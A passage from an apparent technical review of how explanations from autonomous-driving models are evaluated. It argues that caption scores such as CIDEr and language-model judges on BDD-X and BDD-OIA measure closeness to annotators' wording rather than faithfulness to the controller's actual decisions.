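The final score averages the results for $n$ from 1 to 4. The BDD-X word counts allow a rough estimate of the weights. If every use of a word fell in a different explanation, "light" would appear in 23% of explanations and have a weight of 1.46, while "pedestrian" would appear in 2.5% and have a weight of 3.70. A generator therefore gains more by matching "pedestrian" than "light", which should discourage stock phrases a little. The weight depends on how rarely annotators use a word, not on how strongly the thing it names affects the controller.

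The CIDEr-D variant adds a penalty for differences in length, limits the credit for repeated words and multiplies the result by ten. A sentence identical to its only reference normally scores 10, which many papers print as 1,000, so CIDEr figures for driving text can exceed 100.

### Better matching leaves the limit in place

Researchers have long complained that word overlap is a poor measure of meaning. Anderson and colleagues compare a caption about a girl "standing on top of a tennis court" with one about a giraffe "standing on top of a green field". The captions share a five-word sequence, though the pictures have little in common. Two other captions describe the same pot of chopped vegetables without sharing a word.

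Researchers can address this complaint with scores that accept synonyms, compare objects instead of words, or use more references. Vedantam and colleagues collected 50 descriptions per image because they found five too few to establish how most people would describe it. In their pilot study, one ROUGE score matched people's choices 63% of the time with one reference and 77% with five. BDD-X appears to have a single reference for most actions, so a score on it measures closeness to one worker's sentence. More references would better show what annotators in general would write.

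None of these remedies would separate controllers A and B. Every score of this kind is some function $s(y, r)$ of the generated text $y$ and the reference $r$, so two systems that produce the same text for the same clips get the same score, however they arrived at their decisions. Giving the scorer the video would not help either, because A and B received the same video.

*Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats closeness to human explanations as a measure of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and advise against using human-written answers in any test of faithfulness. They argue that a method should explain a model's wrong decisions as well as its right ones, and that human answers reflect what the model should have done.

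If a model mistakenly brakes because of the dashboard indicator, an explanation that faithfully reports this would score badly. So neither a low score nor a high one proves whether an explanation is faithful.

### How far two annotators agree

The agreement between BDD-X workers provides a human baseline for the scores. Two workers annotated each of 998 training videos. They often divided a video differently, and their time intervals overlapped by 0.63 on average, where 1 would mean identical start and end times. For intervals that overlapped by more than 0.5, Kim and colleagues compared the two workers' texts using CIDEr.

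| Texts compared | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Two workers' action descriptions | 142.60 |
| Randomly chosen action descriptions | 39.40 |
| Two workers' justifications | 97.49 |
| Randomly chosen justifications | 28.39 |
| Two workers' justifications, where their action descriptions are identical | 200.72 |
| A justification from a different video with the same action description | 136.72 |

The workers agree far more than they would by chance, so their justifications do reflect something about the clips. They agree less on why the driver acted than on what the driver did. That gap probably comes partly from differences in wording and partly from real disagreement about the reason, but CIDEr does not distinguish between the two.

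The last two rows cover 165 clips for which both workers wrote exactly the same action description, typically a common one such as "the car slows down". Kim and colleagues replaced one worker's justification with one written about another video. The replacement still scored 68% as high as a justification from a worker who had watched the right clip. Knowing the action and the usual reasons for it is therefore enough to earn most of the score.

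Kim and colleagues present the remaining 64 points as evidence that the justifications are relevant to their clips, and that seems right. These 165 clips are easier than the dataset as a whole, so comparing the 136.72 with the best model's 69.52 does not show that the model does worse than borrowing. A fair comparison would require scoring borrowed sentences on the full test set.

### Language models as judges

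Researchers increasingly use a language model as the scorer because it can match sentences with the same meaning but different wording, such as "the signal has turned red" and "the light is red". In the simplest version, they give GPT-4 a question, a human answer and the driving model's answer, and have it grade whether the two answers correspond. CLAIR, the newer score in DriveSafe, also uses a language model.

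*LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark from the self-driving company Wayve, asks questions about four-second driving clips, including what the car should do and why. Lingo-Judge, a small language model fine-tuned on answers that people had marked as correct or incorrect, scores the generated answers. It receives the question, a human answer and the generated answer, but not the video, and outputs the probability that the generated answer is correct. Each test question has two human answers, and the judge keeps the higher of the two results.

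To test the judge, several people rated the answers of 17 models, and the researchers compared each model's average rating with its automatic scores. The Spearman correlation measures how well the ratings and the scores agree on the ranking of the models, and the Pearson correlation measures how closely the relationship between them follows a straight line.

| Score | Spearman | Pearson | Seconds for one evaluation |
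|---|---|---|---|
| Lingo-Judge | 0.950 | 0.993 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4 | 0.941 | 0.988 | 812.4 |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 0.932 | 0.990 | 3,016 |
| METEOR | 0.876 | 0.891 | 8.0 |
| CIDEr | 0.853 | 0.878 | 0.2 |
| BLEU | 0.835 | 0.881 | 0.1 |

With only 17 models, the small differences between Lingo-Judge and GPT-4 don't mean much, apart from the difference in speed. The advantage over word overlap is more convincing. For example, people rated the answers of GPT-4V, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, almost as highly as those of the researchers' own model (56.6% against 57.1%). But GPT-4V's BLEU score was 6.3, compared with 15.0 for the researchers' model, presumably because their model had learned the annotators' style.

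The researchers also fine-tuned a language model that received the questions but no images. It beat GPT-4V on BLEU, with 10.1, and on CIDEr, with 51.0 against 42.8, because it had been trained to match the annotators' phrasing. Lingo-Judge ranks the two correctly, with GPT-4V at 59.6% and the model without images at 38.8%.

That 38.8% is still nearly two thirds of the 60.8% that the researchers' best model scored with video. Many questions about driving have a usual answer, which can be right even when the model has no view of the scene. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) also found this with blank images and GPT scoring. The judge marks such an answer correct, which is consistent with its standard.

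Lingo-Judge is also less reliable on answers whose style differs from its training data. Marcu and colleagues warn that it may score long, incorrect answers highly. They report that it passed 45.4% of the answers from a model called FUYU, while people gave those answers a score of 17.7%. Better training data could probably fix this.

Better data would not help tell controllers A and B apart. A good judge should accept "since the signal has turned red" and reject "because the light is green", which would improve on the scores in the earlier table. But it would also accept "because the light is red" from both controllers. Its high correlation with human ratings would not prevent this, since people reading the same sentences would accept them too. Marcu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not test driving decisions, and their model, like DRAMA's baseline, has no controller.

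### Using caption scores for captions

In fairness, the designers of these scores never meant them to measure faithfulness. Vedantam and colleagues state that CIDEr measures "human-likeness", which they distinguish from quality: "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like". CIDEr measures human-likeness fairly well. When people chose which of two sentences was closer to the way most people described an image, CIDEr gave the chosen sentence the higher score 84% of the time on both of their datasets.

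The evidence that automatic scores measure caption quality is more mixed. Anderson and colleagues compared these scores with human judgments of 15 systems and one set of human captions from a 2015 captioning competition. The correlation with ratings of correctness was 0.58 for BLEU-4, 0.81 for CIDEr, 0.86 for METEOR and 0.89 for SPICE. The correlation with the share of captions that people considered at least as good as a human's was 0.05 for BLEU-4, 0.43 for CIDEr and 0.88 for SPICE. An engineer can learn something from most of these scores about whether a model describes traffic correctly. If the model has no controller, the correctness of its descriptions may be all there is to measure.

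One could also argue that the scores carry indirect evidence, because more faithful models might tend to write better explanations. A score $s(y, r)$ can't vary with the process behind a given text, but different processes often produce different texts. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) offers some support from outside driving. It used GPT-4o to rate the plausibility of language models' explanations, with human explanations as references, and compared the ratings with a measure of faithfulness based on changing the models' internal activations. Plausibility and faithfulness rose together on both language tasks, though the paper urges caution because the sample was small.

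The same might hold for some driving models, particularly if better controllers come to rely on what people rely on. To use CIDEr as a substitute for a faithfulness test, researchers would first have to show that the two agree for driving models, which means running the faithfulness test anyway. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, notes that existing faithfulness tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Any correlation between CIDEr and the test results could also disappear for a new controller that had learned, like A, to follow the car in front.

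## Later models trained on BDD-X: better captions, same question

Scores on BDD-X have risen considerably since 2018. The best of Kim and colleagues' models reached a CIDEr-D score of 69.5 for the reasons it generated, and the reported CIDEr scores of several models published since 2023 exceed 100. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) still calls the dataset a "clean benchmark" for the quality of causal explanations. Yet the best-known newer models omit the link between the text and a controller's attention.

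### ADAPT's shared encoder and separate outputs

ADAPT, by Jin and colleagues, takes 32 evenly spaced frames from the video segment that a worker described. A pretrained video encoder turns them into 784 tokens, each a list of numbers representing a small patch of the picture over two frames. One network, the text head, uses these tokens to write the action and then the reason. It can use the action sentence when it writes the reason. Another network, the control head, uses the same tokens to predict the car's speed and course at every frame after the first.

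In training, the researchers add up the losses of the two heads:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{control}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The control loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded signals. For the text loss, the researchers hide half of the words in the worker's sentences and train the network to fill them in. Both losses adjust the shared encoder, so features that help estimate speed can also be used to generate text. But no loss term compares the two outputs. If the text describes the car stopping while the control head predicts a steady 50 km/h, training penalizes each head only for missing its own label.

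Either of ADAPT's heads can run alone, so deleting the control head would not change the sentences ADAPT writes. In the 2018 model, the text generator at least received the controller's predicted acceleration.

The control head mostly estimates speed from the video rather than choosing it. It predicts speeds for frames that the encoder has already processed, and by the last of them the recorded driver has usually stopped or turned. The text describes what that driver did and adds a reason that an annotator would probably give. Jin and colleagues also built a version for real and simulated cars that takes the last few seconds of camera video and reads the text aloud. It would explain a human driver's braking in the same way.

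### A higher score without a controller

ADAPT scores 102.6 on reasons. Jin and colleagues also trained a version without the control head, which can only write captions. It scored 89.7, 20 points above the 2018 model that followed a controller's attention. The score therefore tracks how well a model captions driving video, and a model can score well without making any driving decision for its text to explain.

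It doesn't follow that a link to a controller is useless, because the two models use very different encoders. Kim and colleagues trained a five-layer network from scratch on images of 160 by 90 pixels, while ADAPT starts from a large pretrained network and uses images of 224 by 224. The comparison between versions of ADAPT is fairer, and there the control head adds 12.9 points. (The paper's prose puts this gain at 7.2, which does not match its table.)

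| Version of ADAPT | Frames | CIDEr, reasons |
|---|---|---|
| No control head | 32 | 89.7 |
| No control head, but control signals as input | 32 | 97.2 |
| Control head predicts speed only | 32 | 88.0 |
| Control head predicts course only | 32 | 88.6 |
| Control head predicts both | 32 | 102.6 |
| Control head predicts both | 8 | 83.7 |
| Control head predicts both | 2 | 62.9 |

The 12.9-point gain appears only when the control head predicts both speed and course. With a head that predicts only one of them, the text is slightly worse than with no control head. This may be a real effect, but the paper gives one score for each version, and some of these differences could be due to chance in training.

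Giving the caption model the control signals as input, without a controller, recovers 7.5 of the 12.9 points. Increasing the number of frames from 2 to 32 helps far more than the control head does.

Joint training also reduced the control head's speed error from 3.4 to 2.5 metres per second, but barely changed its course error. The two tasks evidently benefit from some of the same information, though one cannot tell from the scores what information either head used.

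### Comparing ADAPT with people

ADAPT's score of 102.6 is higher than the 97.49 that two workers' reasons scored against each other, but this doesn't show that ADAPT explains driving better than a person. Kim and colleagues measured the workers' agreement on training videos, where the two workers had often marked different start and end times, while ADAPT receives the exact stretch of video that the reference describes. The metric may also differ, since Kim and colleagues report CIDEr for the workers and CIDEr-D for their models, and Jin and colleagues say only "CIDEr".

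Even on the same clips and with the same formula, a model could score higher than the annotators by giving the most common reason more often than they do. Suppose again that 70% of annotators name the red light and 30% name the stopped car. A model that always names the light agrees with a randomly chosen annotator 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen annotators agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

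The human ratings appear to show an even larger improvement, but it can't be credited to the model because the judges were given different tasks. Judges accepted 90.3% of ADAPT's reasons, compared with 66.0% for the best 2018 model. Jin and colleagues showed their judges the worker's description of the action next to ADAPT's reason, whereas the 2018 judges saw only the reason. "Because the light is red" is easier to accept after "The car stops", and a judge who knows the action also has less to work out from the video.

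The judges accepted 90.0% of ADAPT's action descriptions on their own and 82.7% of its full sentences, which combine the action description with the reason. If a full sentence passes only when both parts do, and the judges kept to the same standard, then the action was wrong in 10.0% of clips, the reason in 9.7%, at least one of them in 17.3%, and both in only 2.4%. So in about three quarters of the clips where ADAPT's action description was wrong, its reason still suited what the driver had done. In those clips, the reason did not depend heavily on the action description ADAPT had just generated.

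### DriveGPT4: words and control values from one model

*DriveGPT4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the two heads with a single language model. The model receives eight frames, the car's current speed and a question, and gives every answer as text, including the speed and turning angle for the next moment. In one example, the car is moving at 2.15 metres per second. The model writes that the car slows down to a stop "since the light ahead became red", then predicts a speed of 2.09 and a turning angle of zero.

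The same weights produce the reason and the numbers, so the two are more closely linked than in ADAPT. In the example, the reason also comes first, so it could affect the predicted speed. Training doesn't require it to, because the researchers turned each clip's action, reason and control values into separate questions with separate answers. The model could answer "why" from the colour of the light and "how fast" from the speed in its input. In this example, a program that repeated the current speed would have given nearly the same number.

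The researchers scored the text against the workers' sentences. They used open-loop evaluation for the driving, comparing the predicted values with what the recorded driver did next, without letting the model drive. DriveGPT4's speed error was 1.30 metres per second and ADAPT's was 3.02, though ADAPT has to estimate speed from the video. On reasons, DriveGPT4 scored 98.7 and ADAPT 80.0 when both used eight frames, both below ADAPT's score with 32 frames.

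These figures come from a test set from which Xu, Zhang and colleagues removed samples with inconsistent control signals and reasoning. Their test groups add up to 1,809 clips, and the original test portion had 2,123, so the filter may have removed about 15%. Filtering is sensible for training, since a reason for stopping attached to an accelerating car is probably a mistake. In a test set, though, it removes some of the clips in which the explanation doesn't match the car's motion.

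Two thirds of the remaining clips are labelled easy, meaning the car is typically stopped, parked or driving straight ahead. DriveGPT4 scored 113.2 for action and reason combined on the easy clips, but 57.3 on the hard ones, which include turns and changing traffic lights. The overall score therefore mostly reflects performance on scenes with routine explanations.

DriveGPT4 learned from 16,000 questions and answers based on BDD-X and another 40,000 written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT worked from a list of detected objects, the car's speed and turning angle, and the BDD-X sentences, including the worker's reason, but did not receive the video. For one right turn, a worker had written that the road was clear to turn. ChatGPT added that the driver pays attention to the positions of other vehicles and makes sure that the road is clear before accelerating. Nothing in its input recorded the driver's attention.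 ChatGPT's answer is a rationalization based on the worker's own rationalization, and a model trained on it learns to describe mental steps that nobody observed.

The ChatGPT material also helps show what CIDEr measures. A version of DriveGPT4 trained without the BDD-X questions had a CIDEr score of only 10.4 on them, but it scored 79 out of 100 on ChatGPT's own questions, with ChatGPT as the judge. It had learned to talk acceptably about driving clips, but its CIDEr score was low without the workers' phrasing.

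### RAG-Driver: retrieving other people's reasons

*RAG-Driver* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) explicitly gives its model workers' explanations to copy from. For each new clip, the system retrieves the two most similar clips from the BDD-X training set. A language model receives those clips with their control signals and the workers' sentences, followed by the new clip with its recorded speed, course, acceleration and curvature. It then generates a description of the action, the reason for it and the next control values.

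The researchers trained the search component to place two clips close together if the workers had described them in similar words. It therefore looks for clips that people would explain in similar ways, but a controller might not respond to the same thing in those clips. In the paper's sample query, the retrieved reason is "Because traffic has stopped in front", and the expected answer for the new clip is identical. As the comparison with borrowed justifications showed, a reason written about another video can score well if the action is the same.

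| Version of RAG-Driver | CIDEr, reasons | Error in speed (m/s) | Error in course (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieved examples | 58.9 | 0.67 | 5.61 |
| Examples chosen by visual similarity | 83.1 | 0.78 | 5.61 |
| Examples chosen by the trained search | 109.1 | 0.69 | 4.48 |

With the trained search, the score for reasons, which measures how closely they match the workers' text, rises by 85%, while the error in speed stays about the same. The error in course falls by a fifth, so the examples have some bearing on control. But with visual similarity, the reasons gain 24 points and the control predictions do not improve.

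On BDD-X, *SafeAuto* (2025) reduced errors in predicting speed by 5.8% and course by 14.1% compared with the best previous results. It also improved the action descriptions, but its reasons scored slightly below the best earlier ones. This again suggests that scores for reasons may not measure insight into the controller.

Yuan and colleagues say that aligning the text with control signals in the examples enables "faithful introspective explanation". Their experiments do not test this claim, because none of them changes a stated cause to see whether the prediction changes. In one failure they report, the model's explanation for slowing down is a stop sign that does not exist. They suspect that the model relied on a spurious correlation in the training data. Stop signs often accompany slowing down, so a model can learn to mention one even when none is present.

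The model was also tested on 58 question-answer pairs from London, with commentary by a professional driving instructor. Its score for reasons fell to 17.1, still above ADAPT's 8.6. London streets look different from American ones, and an instructor speaking in a car may phrase explanations differently from a crowd worker typing them.

### Giving the text generator the planned path

In *Explanation for Trajectory Planning using Multi-modal Large Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2024), Yamazaki, Zhang and colleagues object that models such as ADAPT and DriveGPT4 describe only current or past actions. The Nissan team recorded about two hours of driving in Japan and the paths that a commercial driver-assistance device planned. They drew each path as a coloured line, green for slow and red for fast, and gave it to a text generator with the camera image. Annotators had written the action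 and the reason for each frame.

This is an improvement in one respect, because the text generator now has a machine's plan instead of only a human driver's past movements. All three ways of adding the path raised the BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L scores. But a path, like the control values in the 2018 model, does not show the reason for the manoeuvre.

The captions sometimes got even the planned action wrong. In one clip, the car was slowing for congestion, and the annotator had written that it would slow down because the vehicle in front had. All three versions that received the path as input generated captions saying the car would accelerate gradually because the vehicle in front was accelerating. The researchers attributed this to the use of a single image, which does not show how the other vehicle is moving. That explains the mistake about the other vehicle better than the mistake about the car's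 own plan, which was part of the input.

### What there is to copy

*X-Blocks*, by Zadeh and colleagues, gives the most detailed description of the language in BDD-X, which helps in judging how much a model could achieve just by learning how the workers write. The study analysed 16,392 explanations, which each combine an action with its reason and average 13.8 words. Language models sorted them into 32 types of situation using the text alone. The automatic label matched the human one 91% of the time when two experts had agreed on the type, but only 60% of the time when they had first disagreed and then settled on a label, so the less clear-cut types need some caution.

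A large share of the explanations are about following another vehicle, obeying a traffic signal or keeping to a suitable speed, while explanations about roundabouts or road closures are rare.

Each type of explanation also has its own vocabulary. "Light", "red", "green" and "stopped" are typical of explanations about signals, while "traffic", "slowly" and "steady" are typical of those about following a vehicle. Once a model recognizes the type of scene, it has most of the content words it needs. The grammar is just as regular. Many explanations consist of the car, a verb, sometimes a direction or object, and a cause, as in "The car slows down to let the pedestrian cross".

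In *Comparative study of adapting pre-trained models for driving behavior video captioning*, Mallick, Geiger and Kelava (2026) observed a model learning these regularities. They fine-tuned a video encoder joined to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the action and the reason as one caption. After one pass through the data, the model behaved as if it were choosing between two answers. It learned the most frequent outputs first and added detail only in the last few passes.

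The finished model, which has no control output, scored 105.9. It had scored 3.9 before fine-tuning, so almost all of its score came from training on the workers' sentences. The 105.9 is not comparable with ADAPT's 102.6, which covers reasons alone. DriveGPT4 scored 99.1 for action and reason combined, on a filtered test set. Mallick and colleagues also tried Video-LLaVA, a larger general-purpose video model, without fine-tuning. It scored 1.6 when they asked what the car did and why, and 8.2 when they asked for one sentence with "because" in the middle.

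Given this regularity, Zadeh and colleagues suggest that explanation systems for automated cars could choose from a small set of templates and fill in the details of the situation, which would make the text easier to control and audit. That may well suit passengers, who have little time to take in a sentence. But an engineer could build such a system from the car's speed and a list of visible objects, and its explanations would sound much like the workers' even though it had no information about why the controller braked.

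## BDD-OIA: choosing from 21 fixed reasons

For BDD-OIA (OIA stands for "object induced actions"), Xu and colleagues had annotators tick reasons on a fixed list, whereas the BDD-X annotators had written theirs out. A model trained on these ticks has no phrasing to imitate, but it can still imitate the annotators' choice of reasons.

### What the annotators ticked

In most recorded driving, the driver has little to decide, so Xu and colleagues picked clips that showed at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. Images in BDD-OIA contain an average of 8.0 pedestrians, compared with 1.2 in the larger collection they come from. Workers on Mechanical Turk marked which of four actions were possible in each clip: moving forward, stopping or slowing down, going left, and going right. Going left or right includes changing lanes as well as turning. The workers also marked which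 of the 21 reasons applied, and could choose several actions and several reasons for each clip.

| What the reason concerns | Reasons, with the published number of ticks |
|---|---|
| Moving forward | Green light (7,805), road is clear (4,838), follow traffic (3,489) |
| Stopping or slowing down | Traffic light (5,381), rider (5,255), traffic sign (1,539), other obstacle (455), car (233), person (163) |
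| Why the car can go left | Traffic light allows (885), front car turning left (365), on the left-turn lane (154) |
| Why it cannot go left | Obstacles on the left lane (666), solid line (316), no lane (150) |
| Why the car can go right | On the right-turn lane (6,081), traffic light allows (4,022), front car turning right (2,161) |
| Why it cannot go right | Obstacles on the right lane (4,514), no lane (4,503), solid line (3,660) |

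Some of these counts are hard to believe. Riders appear as obstacles 32 times as often as pedestrians, even though the scenes are full of pedestrians. The workers marked a left turn as possible 5,064 times but ticked the three reasons for turning left only 1,404 times in total, so at least 3,660 left turns have no such reason. Either the workers often left the reason out, or the published table has some numbers in the wrong rows.

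Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) say in *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* that the dataset's reasons are often vague or inaccurate. One clip they show is labelled "traffic light is green", but no traffic light is visible in the picture.

### Reasons why a manoeuvre is possible

The action labels record which actions were open to the driver, not which one the driver took. Xu and colleagues consider the driver's choice misleading as a label, because a driver who goes straight on may also have been free to turn. They tried deriving a single action for each clip from the car's motion sensors. Only 205 of the 11,236 training images were then labelled as a turn or lane change, and a network trained on these labels did badly on both.

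Most reasons in BDD-OIA are therefore conditions that permit or rule out a manoeuvre. "Solid line on the left", for example, can be true of a clip even if the driver never considered going left. BDD-X has permissive reasons too, but its workers attached them to something the driver had done.

The workers probably chose exactly one of "forward" and "stop" for almost every clip, since the two counts add up to 22,923, one less than the number of clips. That makes these labels closer to a real decision than "left" and "right", which mark extra options. If a network marks both "forward" and "left" as possible, another program still has to choose between them.

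An explanation from a network trained on BDD-OIA is faithful if it identifies what made the network mark a manoeuvre as possible or impossible. An engineer could test this by painting out the solid line in the image and checking whether the network's prediction for "left" changes.

### One network with two sets of answers

Xu and colleagues' network starts from an object detector, which they trained beforehand and froze. One branch condenses the whole image into a coarse grid of features, and another takes the features of each object the detector proposes. A selector scores the objects in the context of the scene and keeps the ten highest-scoring ones. The last layers use these to produce a yes or no for each action and each reason.

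The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_A + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_E$$

The action loss $\mathcal{L}_A$ sums the errors on the four actions, and the reason loss $\mathcal{L}_E$ sums the errors on the 21 reasons. Each error is a negative log-likelihood, as in the text loss for BDD-X. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the reason loss counts, and when $\lambda$ is zero, the network learns only actions.

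The researchers report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the network's "yes" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of cases where "yes" is correct that the network finds). A perfect score is 1.

| Version of the network | F1, actions | F1, reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on actions only | 0.675 | – |
| Trained on both, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.734 | 0.422 |
| Trained on reasons only | – | 0.418 |
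| Both, with ten random objects | 0.709 | 0.413 |
| Both, with whole-scene features only | 0.704 | 0.419 |
| Both, with object features only | 0.605 | 0.351 |

Learning the reasons raises the action score from 0.675 to 0.734, and intermediate values of $\lambda$ give intermediate gains. The largest improvement is for going left, from 0.419 to 0.630. Judging by the published counts, answering "yes" to "left" for every clip would score about 0.41, so the network trained without the reasons was hardly better than that.

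Xu and colleagues believe that the reasons teach the network about causes. A network trained only on "slow down" has to infer that the red light matters, while theirs gets the light as a label. They also suggest, more modestly, that extra labels keep a network from overfitting when it has few examples of an action. The loss fits this second explanation at least as well, because it adds the error on "traffic light" to the error on "stop" without marking one as the cause of the other. To separate the two explanations, one could train the network with 21 labels that describe the scene but give no reason for an action, such as the weather or the colour of the nearest car. Xu and colleagues don't report such a test.

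The network scores almost the same on reasons without action training (0.418) as with it (0.422), which makes it harder to treat the reasons as reports of a decision. ADAPT likewise scored well on reasons without its control head.

Replacing the selected objects with random ones lowers the reason score by only 0.009, so the network can apparently tick "obstacle: rider" without much help from the objects its selector picked as relevant. The action score also holds up fairly well without the selected objects, at 0.709. These results are evidence against treating the ten selected objects as the basis for either the actions or the reasons. They don't prove that the reasons are unfaithful, because actions and reasons may both depend on the same whole-scene features.

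Training a model to predict reasons can therefore improve its driving decisions even if the reasons it gives afterwards describe the scene instead of the decision. Those reasons don't describe the scene very well either. The full network scores 0.422 on them, which drops to 0.208 when rare reasons count as much as common ones.

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems*, noticed that the selected objects contributed little and built a network that uses only whole-scene features, with separate branches for actions and reasons. They suggest that the reasons let people check whether the network has learned the correct causal relationships. But because the branches are separate, a correct reason shows only that the reason branch has learned which reasons annotators tick.

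Hu and colleagues tested five open general-purpose vision-language models on BDD-OIA without training them on it. The best, InternVL2-40B, scored close to what marking all four actions as possible in every clip would score. It got 0.705 for forward, 0.625 for stop, 0.438 for left and 0.468 for right, compared with roughly 0.71, 0.63, 0.41 and 0.44. They also show GPT-4V calling all four actions possible in one scene and giving a reason for each.

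### Computing the action from the reasons

A concept bottleneck model first computes a value for each of the 21 reasons, which researchers in this field call "concepts". It then computes the actions from those values alone, so together the values cause the actions by construction. An engineer can change one value by hand and see whether the actions change.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, built such a model for BDD-OIA with DeepProbLog, a system that attaches logical rules to a neural network. The network estimates the probability of each reason, and fixed traffic rules turn these estimates into actions. For going left, the rules are:

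- The car can turn if it is on the left-turn lane, the traffic light allows it or the front car is turning left.
- It cannot turn if there is no lane, an obstacle or a solid line on the left.
- "Left" is possible if the first condition holds and the second does not.

Even here, a true reason may have had no effect in a given clip. For example, if the network has marked a solid line, changing "traffic light allows" makes no difference. Some labels also overlap. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026), who was not part of the BDD-OIA team, checked every combination of inputs in the public version of the rules. "Road is clear" was true exactly when the labels for cars, people, riders and other obstacles were all false, so it adds no information to those four.

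Other designs let the action depend on more than the 21 reasons. CBM-AUC, a network by Sawada and Nakamura that Marconato and colleagues use for comparison, adds values that have no human labels and computes the action from these and the reasons together. A passenger or engineer who reads the reasons therefore sees only some of the causes of the action, because the added values have no names.

### Leakage through soft values

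The values in a bottleneck are usually numbers between 0 and 1, but the reader sees only a yes or no. The number can carry information that the yes or no leaves out, which is called leakage.

Suppose a bottleneck model learns its own last layer instead of using fixed rules. The annotators ticked "obstacle: car" only 233 times, so training on their labels pushes that value towards zero in nearly every clip. A stopped car ahead is still useful for predicting a stop, and the action loss rewards the network for passing the information on by some other route. It might learn these values for "traffic light":

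| What is ahead | Value for "traffic light" | Reason the reader gets | Action, if the last layer stops above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light and stopped car | 0.95 | Traffic light | Stop |
| Red light only | 0.60 | Traffic light | Drive on |

The reason is true of the street in both rows, and the value determines the action. But the choice between stopping and driving on depends on the car, as it did for controller A in the earlier example.

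Fixed rules prevent the last layer from learning a threshold like 0.8, but some leakage is still possible. DeepProbLog treats the reasons as independent given the image. If any one of three obstacles is enough to make the car stop and the network gives each a probability of 0.3, the probability of stopping is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 0.66. The model therefore stops, even though a reader using a cut-off of 0.5 would conclude that none of the three reasons holds.

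Rounding every value to 0 or 1 before computing the action prevents this. It also makes training harder, because a small change in the network's weights usually doesn't change the rounded values, and so gives no indication of which way to adjust the weights. Rounding also doesn't ensure that a label means what its name suggests.

### Right action, wrong meaning

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a model gets the actions right using labels that have acquired the wrong meaning. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has to stop for a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the model learns to mark "red light" for either of them, and never marks "pedestrian":

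| What is ahead | "Red light" | "Pedestrian" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | Yes | No | Stop (correct) |
| Pedestrian | Yes | No | Stop (correct) |
| Both | Yes | No | Stop (correct) |
| Neither | No | No | Go (correct) |

If training rewards only correct actions, this model has nothing left to learn, and more clips would not help because the table already covers every case.

The number of such solutions can be large. Three of the four combinations lead to a stop, and the model can represent each of them as any of the three and still choose the right action. That gives 3³, or 27, ways to assign the labels, and only one is right. For going left in BDD-OIA, six labels make 64 combinations. Seven of them permit the manoeuvre and 57 don't, so Marconato and colleagues' formula gives 7⁷ × 57⁵⁷ ways, or about 10¹⁰⁶. This assumes that every combination occurs and that the network can learn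 any assignment. The count doesn't measure how likely training is to end in a wrong assignment, but correct actions alone clearly do very little to determine what the labels mean.

When the model in the table stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is "because the light is red". This is accurate in one sense, because the value called "red light" did cause the stop. But a reader will think the explanation refers to a traffic light. Since the model was responding to the pedestrian, the explanation is unfaithful in the sense that matters to the reader, and it also describes the street incorrectly.

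The error becomes dangerous when someone reuses the labels under a new rule. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. In the version in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), it may proceed only if no pedestrians are on the street. With the labels in the table, the ambulance would mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

### How good the reasons are on BDD-OIA

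Marconato and colleagues trained several versions on BDD-OIA and averaged ten runs of each. The scores are F1 in percent.

| Version | Actions | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, trained on actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| The same, with a penalty that encourages varied labels | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog, trained on actions and reasons | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Network trained on reasons only, then the fixed rules | 64.8 | 60.3 |
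| CBM-AUC | 70.8 | 62.1 |

When trained without the annotators' reasons, DeepProbLog predicts actions well from reasons that it predicts poorly. For some actions, it predicts the same combination of reasons whatever the true ones are. Training on the annotators' reasons raises its score on reasons by 21 points and lowers its score on actions by three.

In Xu and colleagues' network, by contrast, learning the reasons improved the actions, probably because that network can use any feature of the image to choose an action, even one that no label describes. A bottleneck network has to fit everything useful into 21 labels, which the annotators filled in imperfectly. It can choose actions better if the labels come to mean something different from what the annotators meant. The drop from 71.4 to 64.8 when it learns only to match the annotators is a rough measure of how much this helps.

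Training on the reasons didn't help with left turns. Marconato and colleagues found that the annotators had marked the necessary reasons as absent in many examples, so every version of DeepProbLog learned to mark them as absent too. This fits the low counts in the original table, where thousands of left turns have no reason supporting them.

A model can be very confident about labels it has misused, even when it gets most of them wrong. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) found that DeepProbLog scored 72% on BDD-OIA's actions and 34% on its reasons, with a calibration error of 84% for the reasons. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

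Their remedy, BEARS, trains several networks in turn, rewarding each for correct actions and for disagreeing with the earlier ones about the labels. One network may label both pedestrians and red lights "red light", while another labels them both "pedestrian". Averaging their outputs gives each label a probability of about one half, so the user can see that neither is reliable. On BDD-OIA, this lowered the calibration error to 58% without hurting the action score. The labels still don't have the right meanings, and 58% is a large error, but an engineer is less likely to be misled when the model shows its uncertainty.

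### Work since 2024

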